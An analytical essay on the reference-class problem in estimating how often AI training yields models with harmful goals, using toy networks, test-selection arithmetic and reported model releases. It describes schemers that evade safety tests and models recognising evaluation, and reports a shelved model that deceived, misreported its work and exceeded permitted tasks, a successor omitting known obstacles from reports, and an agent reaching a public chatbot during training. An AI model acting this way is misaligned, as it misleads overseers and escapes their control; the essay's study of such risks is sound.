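Because nobody knows in advance which utilities to try on a large AI system, MacDermott and colleagues extend the score to a class of utility functions, any of which may supply the prediction. Enlarging the class never lowers the score and may raise it, since there are more predictions to choose from. If the class is rich enough, every mouse that follows a fixed rule looks perfectly goal-directed, including the one that always goes left. The alternative is to penalize complicated utilities. An earlier method that MacDermott and colleagues describe does this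 with Solomonoff's language-dependent weights, and infers a probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device".

MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms only in small-scale experiments. Their score measures how well a given goal predicts a network's behaviour, but it is not an agreed rule for deciding which goal the network has. An engineer could still choose to use it as the rule. They could train 1,000 networks from one recipe, score each against a fixed list of utilities on a fixed set of tests, and label each network with its best-scoring utility, or with "no goal" if every score falls below a threshold. The shares of the labels would estimate a probability distribution over goals, but a different list, set of tests or threshold could give a different distribution from the same 1,000 networks.

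## Whether the reference-class problem returns

Suppose the engineer settles on a list of utilities, a set of tests and a threshold, and 50 of the 1,000 networks have a harmful goal. She can then say that her recipe produces harmful goals about 5 percent of the time. But most people want to know about a particular model that a company is about to release, or about advanced AI in general, and neither is a random draw from her 1,000 networks.

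Philosophers call this difficulty the *reference-class problem*. Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that we can classify an event in several ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. The set of cases we use to give the event a probability is its *reference class*. Suppose 4 percent of 50-year-old women die within ten years, but the figure is 9 percent for those who smoke and 2 percent for those who run marathons. A woman who smokes and runs marathons belongs to all three groups, and there may be too few women like her to give a reliable figure.

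Hájek argues that the reference-class problem, usually raised against the view that probabilities are frequencies, affects every account of probability that is informative enough to guide our reasoning. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) makes a similar point about single cases. Reading a probability as a *credence* (a degree of belief) instead of a *propensity* (a physical tendency) doesn't avoid the problem, because we still need to know which objective facts should constrain the belief.

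Hájek separates what the true probability is from which probability we should use. He answers the first question by making every probability relative to a condition. A woman's risk can be 9 percent given that she smokes and 2 percent given that she runs marathons, without contradiction. He concedes that the second question remains. Similarly, "5 percent, given this architecture and training run" can be exactly right, and we can still be unsure whether to rely on it when judging a particular AI.

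### From one run to all future AI

The narrowest class is a single run with its seed. In the toy network, a run that starts with all three parameters at 0 and uses a step size of 1 always ends at OR. Relative to that run, OR has probability 1 and every other behaviour has probability 0. With a step size of 2, the same start always ends at AND. (On real hardware, two runs with the same seed can differ slightly because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order. The order is then part of what varies.)

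If we vary only the starting point, we get the recipe's outcome distribution, in which OR has a probability of 10/27, or about 37 percent. Someone who doesn't know the starting point can reasonably be 37 percent confident that the run will end at OR, even though the starting point already determines the result.

Developers also change their recipes. If they remove *b*, the constant term, from the toy network, it can no longer compute AND. AND must output 0 when only one input is 1, so neither weight can be above 0. But it must output 1 when both inputs are 1, so the weights must add up to more than 0. Three of the nine remaining settings fit the two training examples. They compute *x*1, *x*2 and OR, so counting settings gives each function a probability of 1/3.

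Suppose instead that they keep *b* and let each parameter take five values, from −2 to 2. 19 of the 125 settings fit the examples. Of these, five compute OR, five *x*1, five *x*2 and four AND.

The table shows how these changes affect the probabilities. "Three values" means −1, 0 and 1, and the training rows give every starting point equal weight. The last column gives the probability that the network outputs 1 on the unseen input (1,0), as OR and *x*1 do.

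| Class | OR | *x*1 | *x*2 | AND | Outputs 1 on (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, three values | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Counting, five values | 26% | 26% | 26% | 21% | 53% |
| Counting, three values, no *b* | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| Training, three values, step size 1 | 37% | 30% | 30% | 4% | 67% |
| Training, three values, step size 2 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 89% | 7% |
| Training, no *b*, step size 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 67% |
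| Training, no *b*, step size 2 | 78% | 11% | 11% | 0% | 89% |

Removing *b* while keeping a step size of 2 raises the figure in the last column from 7 to 89 percent. Each row's figure is correct for its own class. But if we know only that a developer trained some version of this network on these two examples, the table doesn't give a single probability for that network.

The widest class is all future advanced AI. It includes recipes that nobody has written and possibly architectures that nobody has invented, so we don't even have a list of its members.

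### Weights over recipes

To combine several recipes into one probability, we need a weight for each:

P(bad outcome) = the sum, over all recipes *r*, of (weight of *r*) × P(bad outcome, given *r*)

If one recipe gives a bad outcome in 5 percent of runs and another in 60 percent, weighting them equally gives an overall probability of 32.5 percent. Weights of 90 and 10 percent give 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5 percent. Repeating the runs would estimate the 5 and the 60 more precisely, but it wouldn't help set the weights.

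The total we get from equal weights depends on how we divide up the recipes. Suppose the safer recipe comes in three versions whose step sizes differ too little to affect the result. If we count them separately, there are four recipes, and the total falls from 32.5 to 18.75 percent. Splitting the paperclip goal into a thousand variants caused the same problem.

Weights can also come from how people use the recipes, but then we have to decide which facts about their use matter. If a company uses the safer recipe for 90 percent of its training runs, a randomly chosen run has a 10.5 percent chance of being bad. If the model from the riskier recipe handles 90 percent of conversations, the chance that a randomly chosen conversation is with a bad model could be 54.5 percent, assuming that model is a typical draw from its recipe.

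For some dangers, whether any model is bad matters more than what the typical model is like. If each of ten independent runs has a 5 percent chance of producing a bad model, the chance of at least one bad model is about 40 percent. If all ten start from the same pretrained network, their outcomes may be correlated, and the chance could be much closer to 5 percent.

For future AI, the weights given to different training recipes are a forecast of what engineers will build. That forecast depends on which methods work, what chips cost and what governments allow, and not much on how many recipes are conceivable. A vast number of recipes might reliably produce AIs with monstrous goals, but they add nothing to the total if nobody uses them. Forecasting is better than counting because we can argue about forecasts using evidence, though forecasts about technology decades away are often poor.

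### Selection after training

Developers test models after training and don't release all of them, so released models form a different class from trained ones. Suppose 30 percent of a recipe's runs produce bad models, and a test catches 90 percent of the bad models without rejecting any good ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 300 produce bad models. The test misses 30 of these, which are released along with the 700 good models, so 30 of the 730 released models are bad, or 4.1 percent. Two people can agree on all these facts and still give different probabilities that a model is bad, because one is counting trained models and the other released models.

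The 90 percent catch rate may not hold for every kind of bad model. Suppose 270 of the bad models are clumsy and the other 30 are schemers, which try to pass the test. A test that catches every clumsy model and no schemers still catches 90 percent of the bad ones. Every bad model released is then a schemer, and schemers make up 4.1 percent of released models, up from 3 percent of trained ones.

Running the test again might not help either. If the test misses bad models at random, a second round would leave about three bad models in 703 (0.4 percent). If the same 30 bad models pass every time, a second round would remove none of them.

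OpenAI recently made a selection of this kind. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. But *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company said it had shelved the release because the model didn't meet its safety and alignment standards. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back.

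GPT-6.1 Astra belongs to the class of models that OpenAI trained but not to the class that it released to the public. Anyone who used only the public models to estimate how often OpenAI's training goes wrong would leave it out.

Rejecting a model can also lead developers to change the recipe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression and continue refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6. This differs from discarding a model and drawing another from the same distribution. In the example with 1,000 runs, redrawing from the same recipe until a model passes gives 4.1 percent however many attempts it takes. If engineers revise the recipe after each failure, the revisions might make the models better, or might mainly help them pass the test.

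On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026) and published its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the report's main findings, which are that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the company evidently doesn't require a new model to beat the previous public one on every measure of honesty before release. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is investigating the cause of the omissions.

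GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and a model that recognizes a test might behave better during it. If the test in the example caught only 50 percent of bad models instead of 90 percent, 150 of the 850 released models would be bad, or 17.6 percent. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That would follow if awareness of tests helps bad models pass, but nobody has published a catch rate for either model, so we can't say how much ground OpenAI would be losing.

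Released models are also the wrong class for harm that happens before release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent that OpenAI had meant to work offline reached a public chatbot during a training run. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI stopped the run. An estimate of how often training itself causes trouble has to include runs like this one, even if they never produce a finished network.

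### Has the problem only moved up a level?

A sceptic could say that fixing the architecture and the training run (the "recipe") gains us nothing. A fixed recipe gives a measure over trained networks, but a claim about future AI needs a measure over recipes. The set of possible recipes is as hard to put a measure on as the set of possible minds. It has no natural boundary, it contains continuous quantities such as the step size, and the same recipe can be described in many ways. If we also fixed the process that produces recipes, meaning the companies, researchers and markets, we would need a measure over possible industries, and we have only one industry to observe.

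The sceptic is right that no level of the hierarchy supplies its own weights. There are three replies, and each works for some claims.

We can check outcome frequencies. If somebody claims that a training recipe gives a bad outcome in 5 percent of runs, we can train 1,000 networks and see whether about 50 are bad. We can't run a similar test of the claim that 5 percent of possible minds are bad.

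Checking predictions against results can help even when people disagree about the class. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once helps to mitigate the problem. When two methods disagree about a large group of cases, the results will count against at least one of them. Suppose one forecaster puts each of 1,000 runs in a class where 5 percent go wrong, and another puts the same runs in a class where 60 percent do. If 200 of the runs, or 20 percent, go wrong, both figures were wrong for these runs. The paper accepts that statistical tools can't solve the problem for an individual case.

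Companies tend to train their largest AI models only once, which leaves no set of repeated training runs in which to count outcomes. The percentages that developers publish usually come from a different reference class, repeated attempts by one finished network. Infobae reports, for example, that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5 percent of attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are useful information about the two networks, but they don't measure how often retraining GPT-6.2 Astra with a new seed would produce an equally skilled attacker. Researchers can repeat runs of smaller models, but applying those results to a large model assumes that the two belong in the same class, which is the point in dispute.

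A specific question also often seems to determine its reference class, with no need to consider the space of all minds. An engineer who wants to know whether rerunning her training recipe would be risky should look at the recipe's outcomes across random seeds. An executive deciding whether to trust models that have passed a certain test should look at models that have passed it.

But the most pressing question is often about the model a company has just trained, and that question doesn't determine a reference class. The training is over, so the model either is a schemer or isn't, and we don't know which. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. That is good advice when the classes are nested, as smokers are within the whole population, but it's less helpful when they overlap. Suppose that 5 percent of a recipe's runs produce schemers,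 and that across all recipes, 40 percent of models that leave obstacles out of their reports are schemers. A model from this recipe that leaves out obstacles belongs to both classes, and it may be the only member of the narrower class that combines them.

Those two figures don't determine the answer, which depends on how much more often schemers from this recipe leave out obstacles than its other models do. If they do so ten times as often, the probability rises from 5 to about 34 percent. If they do so equally often, it stays at 5 percent. So the disagreement about classes becomes a disagreement about a number that researchers could at least try to measure in smaller models. This is progress, although researchers would still have to judge whether the smaller models are similar enough.

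The reply I would expect to do the most work is agreement across classes.

If every plausible recipe gives a bad outcome in 2 to 6 percent of runs, any weighted average of those rates is also between 2 and 6 percent, so nobody has to defend a particular set of weights.

But the range has to cover the recipes people will actually use. If every recipe on the list gives 5 percent and an omitted recipe gives 60, the total passes 10 percent once the omitted recipe's weight exceeds about 9 percent. In the toy network, the training recipes agree completely on the inputs in the training examples but range from 7 to 89 percent on (1,0). Training forces agreement on the inputs it covers, but the dispute about schemers concerns situations that training may never include.

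Defenders of the mind-space argument can also appeal to agreement among weightings, by saying that almost any weighting without very specific information built into it gives friendly goals a tiny share. But "almost any weighting" needs a measure over weightings, just as "most minds" needed a measure over minds. Training also builds in a lot of specific information, since developers train language models on human writing and then reward behaviour that people like. That information might not be enough to make an AI's goals good, but the share of friendly goals under a weighting without it doesn't settle how likely training is to produce them.

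The reference-class problem returns, in a smaller form, when we ask which recipe people will choose. Once the recipe is fixed, a random-number generator supplies the probabilities, and we can partly study people's reasons for choosing one recipe over another. For AI in the distant future we have little evidence, so a probability is mostly a judgment.

### Giving up generality

If the mind-space argument worked, it would apply to every AI anyone could build, including by methods nobody has thought of, regardless of the training data or step size. This generality is much of the argument's appeal, but it is also why the argument has no definite measure.

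By contrast, a claim about one recipe can be definite enough to be wrong, as in "Across seeds, this recipe gives a network with a harmful goal 5 percent of the time, according to this attribution rule." But it applies only to that recipe, and developers change recipes constantly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Someone who had spent those weeks training 1,000 copies of the first model to measure its outcome distribution would have needed a further argument to apply the result to the second.

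Results from one combination of architecture and training apply only to that recipe, but comparing many recipes can restore some generality. If researchers found that the share of bad outcomes stayed near 5 percent across many architectures, sizes and kinds of training data, they would have reason to expect a similar share from the next recipe. If they understood why it stayed there, they could also say which changes would break the pattern. Regulators writing rules for systems not yet designed need this kind of evidence, because they can't predict what those systems will do from a count of possible minds or from the results of a single recipe.
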